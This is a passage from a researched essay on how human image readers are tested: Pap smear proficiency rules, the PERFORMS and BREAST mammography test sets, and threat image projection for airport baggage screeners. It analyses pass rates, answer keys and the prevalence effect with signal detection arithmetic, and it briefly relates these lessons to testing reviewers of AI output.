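Professional societies objected to the test, and the House of Representatives voted in December 2005 to suspend it for a year and in 2008 to replace it with continuing education. The Senate acted on neither bill.

### Ten slides and a scoring table

*Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty for Laboratories Performing Tests*, in the government's online regulations (eCFR), gives the rules as of August 2026. Each reader has two hours to examine ten slides and must score at least 90%. Anyone who fails takes another ten-slide test within 45 days. After a second failure, the reader must retrain, and colleagues must re-examine all the reader's slides until the reader passes a 20-slide test. After a third, the reader must stop working on Pap smears immediately, complete at least 35 hours of further education, and then pass another 20-slide test. The College of American Pathologists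 and the American Society for Clinical Pathology, both professional bodies, now run the approved programmes, according to CMS's *Proficiency Testing Program Requirements*.

Candidates put each slide into one of four categories, and every set contains at least one slide from each. These are the eCFR's points for each answer on a ten-slide test, with technologists' points in brackets where they differ from pathologists'.

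| Correct answer | Answers "unsatisfactory" | Answers "normal or benign" | Answers "low-grade lesion" | Answers "high-grade lesion or cancer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfactory sample | 10 | 0 | 0 (5) | 0 (5) |
| Normal or benign | 5 | 10 | 0 (5) | 0 (5) |
| Low-grade lesion | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 (10) |
| High-grade lesion or cancer | 0 | −5 | 5 (10) | 10 |

A pathologist who gets nine slides right but calls a high-grade lesion normal scores 90 − 5 = 85 and fails. One who gets nine right but calls a normal slide high-grade scores 90 and passes. A technologist also fails for calling one high-grade lesion normal, but scores 95 after calling one normal slide high-grade.

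The test marks pathologists more strictly than technologists because, according to CMS's *Informational Supplement* (2006), pathologists have final responsibility for the diagnosis. If a pathologist is wrong, the patient gets the wrong diagnosis, whereas a technologist who wrongly suspects a slide passes it to a pathologist, who can correct the mistake. For the same reason, it makes little difference whether the technologist called the lesion low-grade or high-grade.

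The table also encourages candidates to lower their criterion. Suppose a pathologist is right about nine slides but can't decide whether the tenth is normal or high-grade. Calling it high-grade guarantees a pass however weak the evidence, while calling it normal risks failure. The same policy would not always serve patients well, since a false alarm can lead to anxiety and unnecessary procedures, some of which can cause infertility. Candidates can also exploit the fact that every set contains a high-grade lesion. Someone who has found none after ten slides can go back and look again.

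### How often a short test is wrong

To see how much luck affects the result, ignore the partial credit and assume that candidates pass if they get at least nine of ten slides right. A reader who is right 95% of the time, independently on each slide, gets all ten right with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9%. The probability of exactly nine is 10 × 0.95⁹ × 0.05, or 31.5%. This reader therefore passes about 91% of the time. For someone who is right only 80% of the time, the two figures are 10.7% and 26.8%, which gives a 38% chance of passing. Longer tests with the same 90% pass mark give these results:

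| Slides | Correct answers needed | Reader right 95% of the time passes | Reader right 90% of the time passes | Reader right 80% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 91% | 74% | 38% |
| 20 | 18 | 92% | 68% | 21% |
| 40 | 36 | 95% | 63% | 8% |
| 60 | 54 | 97% | 61% | 3% |

Adding slides to the test mostly helps to exclude weak readers. It makes little difference for a reader whose ability is exactly at the pass mark, who will pass any test about half the time or slightly more. New York State, which ran its own testing programme, told a federal advisory committee in 2006 that ten slides could not separate competent readers from incompetent ones. It proposed testing readers on 40 to 60 slides every five to ten years.

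New York's representative also argued that wrong passes matter more than wrong failures. A good reader who fails will probably pass the retest, while a weak one who passes keeps reading patients' slides until the next test. The retest rules increase this imbalance. Under the simplified rule, a reader who is right 95% of the time has less than a 1% chance of failing two ten-slide tests in a row. A reader who is right 80% of the time has a 61% chance of passing at least one before anyone has to arrange training.

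The most dangerous error is calling a high-grade lesion normal, and a test set may include only one slide that can catch it. A pathologist who misses one in five of these lesions, and makes no other mistakes, will pass such a set 80% of the time.

### Who passes

Pathologists who work without a technologist did worst in the first national results. The 2005 to 2012 figures below come from CMS's *National Cytology Proficiency Test Results*, and the 2025 figures come from CMS's *Cytology GYN Proficiency Testing Statistics*.

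| Passed the first test | 2005 | 2006 | 2012 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 91% | 95% | 97% | 97% |
| Technologists | 93% | 95% | 97% | 97% |
| Pathologists with a technologist | 90% | 95% | 98% | 97% |
| Pathologists without a technologist | 67% | 83% | 90% | 84% |

The improvement after 2005 may mean that readers got better, but candidates had also become familiar with the format, and by 2006 the testing bodies had tried out their slides on other readers first. Some weak readers may also have given up the work. According to the *Final 2005 National Cytology Proficiency Testing Results*, 1,177 of 12,831 people failed the first test and 110 failed the second, but only 60 took the third. Eight of those failed and had to stop reading Pap smears.

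There could be a fair number of weak readers even with a pass rate of 97%. In 2025, 290 of 8,535 people failed the first test. If all those who failed were right 80% of the time, the simplified rule implies that there were about 465 such readers, of whom about 175 passed. The real number could be higher or lower, because accuracy varies from reader to reader and some good readers fail by bad luck.

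Part of the gap between the two groups of pathologists may come from help during the test. Pathologists who normally work with a technologist can choose a slide set that a technologist has already screened, and they see the technologist's marks and diagnosis, as they would at work. Their scores therefore partly reflect the technologist's skill, although the law calls for a test of individuals.

### Three pathologists and an answer key

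A consortium of professional societies, whose members had to take the test, criticized it in *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations* (Birdsong, Howell and colleagues, 2006). The paper argued that agreement among three pathologists is too weak a basis for an answer key. Experienced readers often disagree about Pap smears, and the regulations do not require the three to judge each slide independently.

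The societies wanted testing bodies to add field validation, which means giving each slide to many working readers before anyone's result depends on it. In one scheme they described, a slide had to attract at least 20 responses, with at least 90% in the right broad group and a standard error of no more than five percentage points. Under the last condition, 90% agreement among 20 responses isn't enough. If 18 of 20 responses are right, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 20), or 6.7 percentage points, so the slide needs either 19 right answers out of 20 or more responses.

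Many slides failed even though three experts and the donating laboratory had agreed on the diagnosis and tissue samples had confirmed the lesions. Among conventional slides, 31.8% of those with low-grade lesions and 9% of those with high-grade lesions failed. For ThinPrep, a newer method that suspends the cells in liquid, the failure rates were 15.8% and 17.6%. More than half of the "unsatisfactory" slides failed with either method. This is good evidence that an answer key made by three experts can poorly predict what competent readers will say. The objection was sound, and CMS accepted much of it. By 2006 the approved programmes were validating their slides this way, although the regulations still did not require it in August 2026.

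Field validation has a drawback that the societies said little about. If a biopsy proves a lesion to be high-grade but a third of readers call the slide normal, the slide will fail validation and be dropped from the test, even though it shows exactly the kind of cancer that laboratories miss. A test of slides that nearly everyone reads correctly will also have a high pass rate, however readers do on harder slides at work. Leaving out disputed slides is reasonable when the test decides whether someone should lose a job, but a tester measuring how many cancers a laboratory misses would want to keep the disputed slides that a biopsy has settled. Makers of tests for AI overseers will face the same choice about errors that are real but hard to see.

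Slides that pass validation can still differ in difficulty. Birdsong and colleagues cited a workshop in which 92% and 94% of participants correctly identified two low-grade slides, but only 66.7% identified a third. If a good reader has a 95% chance of getting each of ten slides right, her risk of failing under the nine-out-of-ten rule is 9%. If her chance on one of those slides is only two thirds, the risk rises to 17%. Under the regulations, sets should be comparable, but the pass mark stays at 90% even when they are not. The makers of the doctors' licensing exam can adjust for a harder form by equating, which would be difficult with ten slides. The objection therefore holds with or without validation. A longer test would reduce the problem because one hard slide would count for less.

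The societies also objected to the scoring. By 2006, guidelines recommended colposcopy (a close examination of the cervix) after either a low-grade or a high-grade result, so the societies saw little reason to take five points from a pathologist who confused the two. That objection seems right. Their case for scoring a missed cancer no lower than a false alarm was weaker, because a missed cancer usually does the patient more harm than a needless examination.

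### Testing every year

The societies thought annual testing was excessive and asked for a five-year interval for most readers. They pointed out that nobody had shown a reader's skill declines within a year, and that doctors renew their specialist certificates every six to ten years. New York's experience supports them, since failure rates there did not rise when the state moved from testing every year to every two years.

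But another reason to give such a short test often is that each one misses so many weak readers. A reader who is right 80% of the time has a 61% chance of getting through any one year without failing twice, but only an 8% chance of doing so five years in a row. If the same ten-slide test were given every five years, she would have a 61% chance of working until the next one with no retraining or extra checks. The societies' longer interval would make sense only with a much longer test, such as the one New York proposed.

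The regulations also waste information by judging each year's test separately. After five years a reader has answered 50 questions. If CMS pooled the answers and required 45 to be correct, a reader who is right 95% of the time would pass 96% of the time, and one who is right 80% of the time would pass 5% of the time. Pooling would require no more slides than the present test. It would take longer to reveal a sudden decline in a reader's accuracy, so the yearly result would still be useful.

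### Individuals or laboratories

Most laboratories let staff consult one another about difficult slides. The societies argued that testing people alone ignores this practice, and that testing the whole laboratory would also show whether its checks work. CMS replied that the law's wording requires it to test individuals. It added that its inspectors were still finding serious misdiagnoses, and that Maryland's results had revealed weak individuals and groups, such as pathologists working without technologists, that an overall laboratory score would probably have hidden.

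Arithmetic supports CMS on the last point. If four people in a laboratory are right 95% of the time and a fifth is right 80% of the time, the average is 92%, and the laboratory meets a 90% standard. Patients whose slides go to the fifth person still face a 20% error rate. Maryland's lone pathologists are a less convincing example, because testing a laboratory with only one reader also tests that reader.

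Consultation also helps only when the reader has doubts. A technologist who overlooks the abnormal cells has no reason to ask anyone about the slide. Laboratories must re-examine a random 10% of the slides that their staff report as normal, so about nine in ten such mistakes get no second look. The societies are right that individual tests reveal little about how well colleagues correct one another, but wrong to suggest that a laboratory's own checks would reliably expose a weak reader. An organisation that depends on human reviewers would do well to test each reviewer alone as well as the whole process.

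### Working conditions

Consumer groups had complained about the test conditions long before the societies did. In 1993 the Consumer Federation of America and Public Citizen sued the government because the test allows far more time per slide than the job does. A technologist may examine up to 100 slides in a minimum of eight hours, or 12.5 an hour, but the test allows two hours for ten slides, or five an hour. A federal court agreed in 1995 that this did not match the normal working conditions the law refers to, and CMS proposed to cut the time to 45 minutes. Nearly all of the roughly 760 comments it received opposed the change. An appeals court then gave the government another chance to justify the original limit, and in 2000 CMS reinstated it. The agency explained that 100 slides a day is a maximum and that the test includes more abnormal slides and unfamiliar stains and forms.

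These are fair reasons for allowing extra time, but they also raise doubt that the result carries over to the job. Readers taking the test know that lesions are present and have time to search for them, while at work they may be tired and expect the next slide to be normal.

A newer and probably more serious difference is that in many laboratories a computer scans each slide and chooses what the technologist looks at. *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* (Khalbuss, Pantanowitz and Parwani, 2011) describes one system that directs the technologist to about 22 small areas, called fields of view, and another that picks the ten most likely to contain an abnormality. If the technologist sees nothing wrong in these fields, the laboratory can report the slide as normal without anyone searching the rest. One British trial found computer-assisted reading 8% less sensitive than manual reading for the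 more serious lesions, while other studies found it more sensitive.

The test requires candidates to search whole glass slides, which these technologists may seldom do in their work. It can't measure whether they notice when the computer has directed them to the wrong places. Birdsong and colleagues called this inconsistent with the law. Their objection remains the strongest, although one of them worked for TriPath Imaging, which made such equipment.

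### The regulator's evidence

CMS could cite one direct comparison between the test and the job. In the 1990s a government contractor re-examined 500 slides previously reported by each of 85 readers, and compared the readers' accuracy on those slides with their scores on a ten-slide test. The two were moderately correlated. A ten-slide score is noisy, so the link between ability on the test and ability at work may be stronger. CMS conceded that the researchers had not field-validated the test slides or had three pathologists settle the right answers for the 42,500 re-examined slides. The study gives some support to the idea that people who do well on the test also do well at work, but it does not show that testing them prevents missed cancers.

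The test is at least cheap. CMS estimated that staff time, travel, shipping and lost work cost between $1.5 million and $5.5 million a year in 2005 dollars. With 65 million Pap smears a year, that comes to between two and nine cents per smear, not counting most of the testing bodies' running costs. At that price, the test would be worth having even if it prevented only a few missed cancers.

In 2009 CMS proposed changes that addressed several of the objections. Readers would take a 20-slide test every two years, testing bodies would have to field-validate the slides, and missing one high-grade lesion would no longer mean automatic failure. Replacing two short tests with one longer one would mainly have reduced failures among good readers. Under the simplified rule, a reader who is right 95% of the time has a 16% chance of failing at least one of two annual first tests, but only an 8% chance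 of failing a single 20-slide test. For a reader who is right 80% of the time, the chance would have fallen from 86% to 79%. The new scoring would also have made it much easier for readers who miss high-grade lesions to pass. The pathologist in the earlier example, who calls one in five high-grade lesions normal and makes no other mistakes, has a 36% chance of failing at least one first test in two years if each annual set contains one such lesion. Under the proposal, with two such lesions in a set and one miss allowed, the chance would have been 4%. CMS had not adopted the changes by August 2026, and the regulations still required ten slides a year.

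## Mammogram readers and the PERFORMS test sets

British breast screening lets researchers compare test results with job performance for many more readers than the 85 in the Pap smear evidence. Women in the programme have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every three years, and two people read each one. If they suspect cancer, the programme recalls the woman for further examination. The programme records how many women each reader recalls and how many cancers each one finds. Since 1991, readers have also taken tests in a scheme called PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening). More than 800 people take part, about half of them radiologists and most of the others radiographers with extra training.

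### Sixty difficult cases

Readers receive a set of 60 cases twice a year. Screening centres send in difficult mammograms, and expert radiologists judge how hard and how suitable each one is, according to PERFORMS. Readers examine the images at their workplace, decide whether they would recall each woman, and mark any abnormalities they see.

About a third of the cases in a PERFORMS set are cancers. In ordinary screening, readers find cancer in about 8 women in every 1,000, so a random set of 60 cases would contain no cancers 62% of the time. A tester would need about 2,500 ordinary mammograms to include 20 cancers. Even 20 cancers give only a rough measure of a reader's detection rate. If a reader catches 86% of them, the standard error is √(0.86 × 0.14 ÷ 20), or about 8 percentage points, which is one reason to repeat the test.

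The answer key is more reliable than the one for Pap smears, where agreement among three pathologists determines the answer for most slides. Biopsies confirm all the cancers in PERFORMS, and the organisers accept a mammogram as normal only if the woman's next one, three years later, is also normal. They also use biopsy reports to mark where each cancer is. In 2023 an expert rechecked the locations of 328 cancerous lesions, according to *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (2025), which uses the same test sets.

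Some harmless lumps look just like cancer on a mammogram, so a biopsy result can't show whether a reader was right to be suspicious. The feedback readers receive therefore includes an expert panel's opinion on whether recall was appropriate for the normal and benign cases. An answer key for AI overseers might also need both the correct answer and an expert opinion on whether querying the output was reasonable, since a careful reviewer will sometimes query an output that turns out to be correct.

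The test separates beginners from experienced readers. Chen (2016), in *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers on the PERFORMS scheme*, reported that 59 new participants found 72% of the cancers in one set, while 726 experienced readers found 86%. A screening service mostly needs to tell experienced readers apart from one another, which is harder.

### The ROC curve

Testers can calculate a reader's d′ from her hit rate and false alarm rate at one threshold. They learn more if they ask how suspicious each case looks and work out both rates for every threshold she might have used. Suppose a reader rates 20 cancers and 40 healthy cases from 1 (clearly normal) to 5 (clearly cancer), with these invented results:

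| Rating | Cancers | Healthy cases | Hit rate if she recalls at this rating or above | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 75% | 10% |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 85% | 25% |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 95% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 100% | 100% |

Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.89 here, which means that across all pairs of one cancer and one healthy case, the reader gave the cancer the higher rating 89% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. When the two groups of cases follow bell curves of equal width, the AUC is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below d′ ÷ √2, so a d′ of 1.13 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.79.

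The AUC does not depend directly on how many cancers the set contains, which makes it useful for a test with so many cancers. But it gives a lot of weight to thresholds that no reader would use. In the example, more than half the area comes from the part of the curve where the reader would recall at least half of all healthy women. Two readers with the same AUC can therefore differ in how many cancers they detect at the low false alarm rates that matter in screening.

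### Test scores and daily detection

Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?*, compared the PERFORMS AUCs of 447 readers with their records over three years of screening. Readers with higher AUCs tended to find more cancers, but the correlation was only 0.19. With that correlation, a reader in the bottom half on the test has about a 56% chance of being in the bottom half for cancer detection, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

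The AUC did not correlate significantly with how many women a reader recalled (−0.06). The AUC measures discrimination, while the recall rate depends largely on the reader's criterion, so the lack of correlation is not a failure of the test. But a good AUC does not ensure that a reader recalls a sensible number of women. The researchers also sorted readers into four groups by whether their detection and recall rates were high or low. Readers with high detection rates had higher AUCs than those with low detection and high recall rates, but the grouping accounted for only about 3% of the variation in AUC.

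These results are weak partly because daily records are also a poor measure of skill. *Look how far we have come*, which covers training programmes for screen readers, notes that audits can take several years to gather enough data to classify a reader. The English programme requires at least 1,500 mammograms a year as first reader, before a colleague has given an opinion. A reader who does the minimum for three years sees 4,500 mammograms and about 36 cancers, give or take 6 by chance.

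Readers' detection rates had a standard deviation of about 1.55 per 1,000 women. Among readers who read only the minimum number of mammograms, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.32 per 1,000, so the reliability of their detection rates would be 1 − (1.32² ÷ 1.55²), or about 0.28. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.19 by the square root of 0.28 corrects for this unreliability and gives 0.36. Many readers do more than the minimum, so the correlation between the test and a reader's long-run detection rate is probably between 0.19 and 0.36. Even a correlation of 0.36 would leave most of the difference between readers unexplained, though some of it must come from differences in the women they screen.

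An earlier analysis by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2018), presented at the British Society of Breast Radiology's annual meeting, matched test and screening records for 533 readers. It used a different measure, positive predictive value, which is the share of recalled women who have cancer, and found a Kendall's tau of 0.141. Leaving ties aside, this means that any two readers ranked in the same order on the test and in daily screening about 57% of the time. The researchers called the correlation strong and concluded that the test "accurately" reflects real screening. But 57% is not strong, since chance alone would give 50%. The correlation was statistically significant, but with 533 readers even a weak one can be.

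Positive predictive value also has a drawback as a measure of safety, because a reader who recalls only women with obvious cancers will have an excellent score but miss all the subtle ones. The two analyses probably share many readers, so they should count as roughly one piece of evidence. They are good evidence both that PERFORMS measures something relevant to the job and that a service could not rely on it to rank its staff.

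### Who improved after the Australian test

Australia has a similar scheme, the Breast Screen Reader Assessment Strategy (BREAST). Its sets typically contain 60 cases, about 20 of them cancers, and software marks the answers immediately. Qenam, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, studied 41 readers in New South Wales. They compared each reader's detection rates in the two years before and the two years after the year of the first test. The study therefore measured change in detection, and a reader who was already excellent could show no change.

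The median rate rose from 55.2 to 61.6 cancers per 10,000 mammograms, but the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Rates went up for 28 readers and down for 13. The change correlated positively with readers' hit rate on the test (0.69), negatively with the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared (−0.53), and hardly at all with the AUC (0.07).

This pattern suggests that the readers who went on to find more cancers differed from the others in their criterion. On the test, the median reader in the improved group caught 92.5% of cancers and raised false alarms on 33.5% of healthy cases, compared with 85% and 17% in the other group. A rough calculation from these medians gives a d′ of 1.87 for the readers who improved and 1.99 for those who did not, so discrimination was about the same. The criterion was −0.51 for the improved group and −0.04 for the other. Perhaps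 people who are ready to act on a suspicion gain more from practice and feedback. The readers who improved may also have begun to recall more women at work, which the study did not analyse.

Chance may also explain some of the improvement. The readers who improved had started with lower rates (a median of 52.7, compared with 61.8 for the others), as would be expected if their earlier rates were low partly by chance. A typical reader in the study saw about 3,800 mammograms a year, and at that volume the difference between one two-year rate and another has a standard error of about 12 per 10,000. The median rate in each group changed by less than that. A correlation of 0.69 with such a noisy outcome is surprisingly high, and it would need to be replicated in another group of readers before a screening service used test results to decide whom to train.

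### Reading in the laboratory and in the clinic

Like candidates in the Pap smear test, people taking PERFORMS know that disease is present. Cancers are much rarer in the clinic, and people who rarely see a target tend to need more evidence before they report one. Recalling a healthy woman on the test also causes no anxiety or unnecessary biopsy. Both differences should make readers more willing to recall women during the test. Knowing that their answers will be marked could make them read more carefully, or just make them more cautious about missing a cancer.

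Researchers call the combined result the laboratory effect, and Dutch screening may be an example. A laboratory study published in 2005 predicted that if radiologists recalled 2% of women, they would find 4.52 cancers per 1,000. By 2011, Dutch radiologists were recalling 2.14% and finding 6.3 per 1,000, about 40% more than predicted. Sechopoulos, Abbey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of reader performance during interpretation of breast cancer screening*, suggest that the artificial setting may explain the difference. New equipment probably explains some of it, since Dutch screening had moved from film to digital images by then. Blanks, Given Wilson and colleagues (2018) analysed 11.3 million screening tests and found that when England made the same change, detection rose by 14% with almost no change in recall.

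Sechopoulos and colleagues designed the Recall and detection Of breast Cancer in Screening (ROCS) trial to draw an ROC curve from real screening. Radiologists did their normal work beside a tablet that showed a bar running from green to red. After each mammogram, they swiped the bar to rate how suspicious the image looked, staying right of centre if they wanted to recall the woman. A webcam photographed the case number on their screen, so the researchers did not have to modify the certified medical software. In a pilot session of 164 cases, the tablet slowed the radiologist by about 8%. The radiologists knew that researchers were collecting their scores, but cancers were as rare as usual and every decision affected a patient.

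The results took seven years because the researchers had to wait for cancers that appeared after a normal reading. van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, analysed 40,829 readings by 21 radiologists. In 315 of them, the woman received a cancer diagnosis within about two years. The radiologists had flagged 236 of these readings (a 75% hit rate) and 685 of the other 40,514 (a 1.7% false alarm rate). The AUC was 0.91.

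Those two rates give a d′ of 2.79, which would imply an AUC of 0.98 if the usual bell-curve assumptions held. They do not, because some women who turned out to have cancer received scores as low as healthy women did. Many of their cancers were probably invisible at the time. Sechopoulos and colleagues cite evidence that only about half of the cancers diagnosed between screening rounds are visible on the previous mammogram. A d′ calculated from a single threshold can therefore make detection look better than it is when some targets are invisible.

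According to the curve, if each radiologist flagged one more woman in every 100, they would find 0.29 more cancers per 1,000 women, or one for every 34 extra women flagged. If they flagged one fewer in every 100, they would miss 0.65 more cancers per 1,000, or one for every 15 fewer women flagged. Van der Waal and colleagues conclude that the present threshold is about right, although that depends on how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing one cancer.

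In both ROCS and the 2005 study, the gain in detection levels off when radiologists recall between 2% and 3% of women. The laboratory study therefore seems to have got the shape of the trade-off right, although its prediction of the detection rate was too low. ROCS did not compare radiologists' scores on a test set with their performance in daily reading, so it can't show whether a laboratory test ranks individual radiologists correctly.

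### A set designed to reduce false alarms

In October 2021 PERFORMS offered an optional extra set to help readers recognise features that do not need further investigation, because false alarms in the programme were increasing. Chen, James and colleagues (2023) reported in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening readers?* that 409 readers examined it. Among the 317 who also took the ordinary sets before and after it, the share of cases recalled fell from 37.1% in the first to 34.5% in the second, and the share of healthy cases correctly cleared rose from 83.3% to 88.0%.

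The figures suggest that readers gave fewer false alarms without missing more cancers, so they had probably not just become more reluctant to recall anyone. If about two thirds of the cases in each set did not need recall, the drop in false alarms accounts for the whole drop in recalls, and the hit rate stayed about the same. But the two ordinary sets contained different cases, and the healthy ones in the later set may have been easier to recognise. A comparison with readers who skipped the extra set would have helped to rule this out, but the published summary does not include one. It also has no data from daily screening, so it does not show whether fewer healthy women were recalled.

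### What happens to a low scorer

Readers see their results as soon as they finish a set, and they receive an anonymous comparison with their colleagues once everyone has taken it. The scheme judges readers against one another rather than against a fixed pass mark. It identifies a reader as an outlier if her AUC or the share of cancers she found is more than one and a half times the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of readers) below the 25th percentile. The organisers then tell the reader and the regional quality assurance office, which can arrange a review of her work or more training.

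The organisers of PERFORMS call it an "educational self-assessment and training scheme". It does not license anyone, but *Implementing remote image reading in the NHS breast screening programme* lists "PERFORMS or equivalent" among the requirements for readers. The health service's *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* (2024) calls for a yearly comparison of readers' results in such schemes with their daily records. At their annual appraisal, readers should also discuss their recall and detection rates and the cancers they missed but a second reader caught. National training centres offer individual tuition to radiologists with a specific problem.

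The health service has since copied the approach for lung cancer screening, where all radiologists must take a test called PERFECTS every year. According to *Ensuring radiology reporting quality across a national lung cancer screening program* (2026), the organisers may monitor mild outliers in the next round, while severe outliers may have to resit the test and discuss their results with the radiologist in charge.

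The evidence would not justify making people stop reading mammograms because they repeatedly did poorly on PERFORMS, as Americans must stop reading Pap smear slides if they keep failing their test. Between 2013 and 2016, 56 of 452 English readers were outliers on at least one PERFORMS set. In daily screening they found an average of 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.9 for the rest, and recalled about the same share of women. The lower rate is a good reason to look more closely at an outlier's work. But detection rates varied widely within both groups, and if someone picked one reader from each at random, the outlier would have the higher rate more than a third of the time.

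The scheme could also miss a decline shared by all readers, because it compares them with one another rather than with a fixed standard. If new equipment or poor training made everyone miss more cancers, the usual range of scores would fall too, and the scheme might identify no more outliers than before. The programme would have to notice the decline from its detection rates or from the number of cancers that appear between screening rounds, which can take years to become clear.

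## Airport screeners tested with projected threats

Everyone who takes a PERFORMS set knows that it is a test, but airports also test their X-ray screeners without warning during ordinary work. A screener examines images of cabin baggage and either clears each tray or rejects it, usually for a colleague to search by hand. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reports that the decision often takes only about six seconds. Objects in the images overlap and show through one another. Software colours metal blue and most explosives orange, but harmless metal objects are also blue and food is also orange.

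Training doesn't make all screeners equally good at spotting threats. *XRIndex* (Rusconi, Ferri and colleagues, 2015) cites evidence that some of the weakest trained screeners may do worse than the best untrained ones, so airports have good reason to check screeners individually.

### How the software plants a threat

Threat image projection uses a library of X-ray images of guns, knives, bombs and other threats. As a passenger's bag goes through the machine, the software may choose one of these images, pick a position and angle for it, and merge it with the image of the bag. It has to adjust the colour and brightness wherever the threat overlaps the passenger's belongings. The screener sees the combined image and decides as usual.

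A message then informs screeners when they have found a projected threat or failed to respond to one in time (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*). Another message appears if they reject a bag without a projection. The system records the responses, and the airport calculates each screener's hit rate. At many airports under European rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass an image test before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

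A hit rate is hard to interpret without a false alarm rate. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, describes a field study in which the hit rate fell by two percentage points during sessions of up to 30 minutes, but only when screeners were busy. The researchers had no false alarm rates, so they could not tell whether screeners had become worse at detecting threats or less willing to reject bags. An airport can reduce this problem by also recording how many ordinary bags each screener rejects.

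### Covert tests with real objects

A scheduled examination gives all screeners comparable images, which makes their scores easier to compare, but the screeners know that threats are coming. Projection shows their ordinary habits better, but it tests only how they read the image, because the message appears before anyone opens the bag. In a covert test, someone tries to carry a real or mock weapon through the checkpoint, so the result also depends on the body scanner, the pat-down and the hand search.

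In June 2015 ABC News reported that, in covert tests by the US Department of Homeland Security, investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, a failure rate of 96%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites 95% as a miss rate for baggage screeners, but the tests covered more than baggage. In one test, officers patted down an investigator and missed a fake explosive taped to his back. The full results are classified, so outsiders do not know how the department chose the airports, weapons and hiding places. Seventy attempts are also far too few to show which individual screeners are weak.

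### The prevalence effect

Real bombs and guns are so rare in baggage that most screeners will seldom or never see one at work. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which they call the prevalence effect. In the experiment that started this research, untrained people searched simulated baggage for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

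Experts can also miss more in routine work than in a laboratory test. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes a study in which radiologists in a laboratory read 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer. The researchers also slipped the same cases into the hospital's normal work over many months. Radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers there, more than twice the share they missed in the laboratory.

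Some of the most extreme figures come from a smartphone game in which players look for banned items in baggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%. The rare and common items were different objects, so differences in how hard they were to recognise may explain some of the gap.

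| Searchers | Share with a target when rare | Hit rate when rare | Share with a target when common | Hit rate when common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people, simulated baggage | 1% | 70% | 50% | 93% |
| Radiologists, mammograms | under 1% | about 70% | 50% | over 85% |
| Game players, each banned item | under 0.15% | 27% | over 1% | 92% |

Some of these misses are mistaken button presses. People who press "no target" hundreds of times in a row may press it again before they have finished looking. In one experiment, people caught many of these mistakes when they could correct their last answer. But in a later experiment that also allowed corrections, people still often missed some kinds of rare target.

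### How a higher criterion causes misses

Signal detection theory can explain why screeners miss more threats when threats are rare, without assuming that they become worse at recognising them. Suppose a screener has a d′ of 2, so bags with threats look on average two standard deviations more suspect than harmless ones. A neutral criterion for rejecting a bag lies halfway between the two averages. With that criterion, the screener catches 84% of threats and wrongly rejects 16% of harmless bags. If threats become rare and the criterion rises by one standard deviation, to the level of the average threat, the screener catches 50% of threats and wrongly rejects about 2% of harmless bags.

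This screener can still tell threats from harmless bags as well as before, but misses three times as many threats. Needless searches drop from 159 to 23 per 1,000 harmless bags. Managers will notice the shorter queues but probably won't notice the missed weapons.

If 1% of bags contained threats, the same screener would get the highest percent correct by catching only about 10% of the threats. That would be a terrible policy at an airport, where a missed threat can kill hundreds of people.

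*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see whether the criterion or d′ changes when targets are rare. The criterion was higher by an average of 1.8 standard deviations of the scores in these experiments, while the average change in d′ was small and not statistically significant. The 1.8 figure may be too high, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, as would happen if journals preferred striking results. The researchers also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

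Telling people how common threats are does not seem to be enough to set their criterion. Buser had 71 professional screeners examine images in two one-hour sessions, one with threats in an eighth of the bags and the other with threats in half. The screeners knew these proportions beforehand, but their criterion kept shifting and settled only after the first 20 minutes. Hits and false alarms were both lower in the session with fewer threats.

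### Who counts as a good screener

Buser's screeners also worked faster and had a higher d′ when threats were rarer. Buser attributes the higher d′ to how it is calculated, because he considers it implausible that screeners became better at detection by having less to detect. The usual formula assumes that impressions of harmless bags and of bags with threats vary equally. But impressions of threats may vary more, since some guns are obvious and some explosives are very hard to recognise.

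A measure called dₐ allows for this:

dₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

Here s is the spread for harmless bags divided by the spread for bags with threats. If the two spreads are equal, s is 1 and dₐ equals d′. In baggage experiments, s is often between 0.5 and 0.65.

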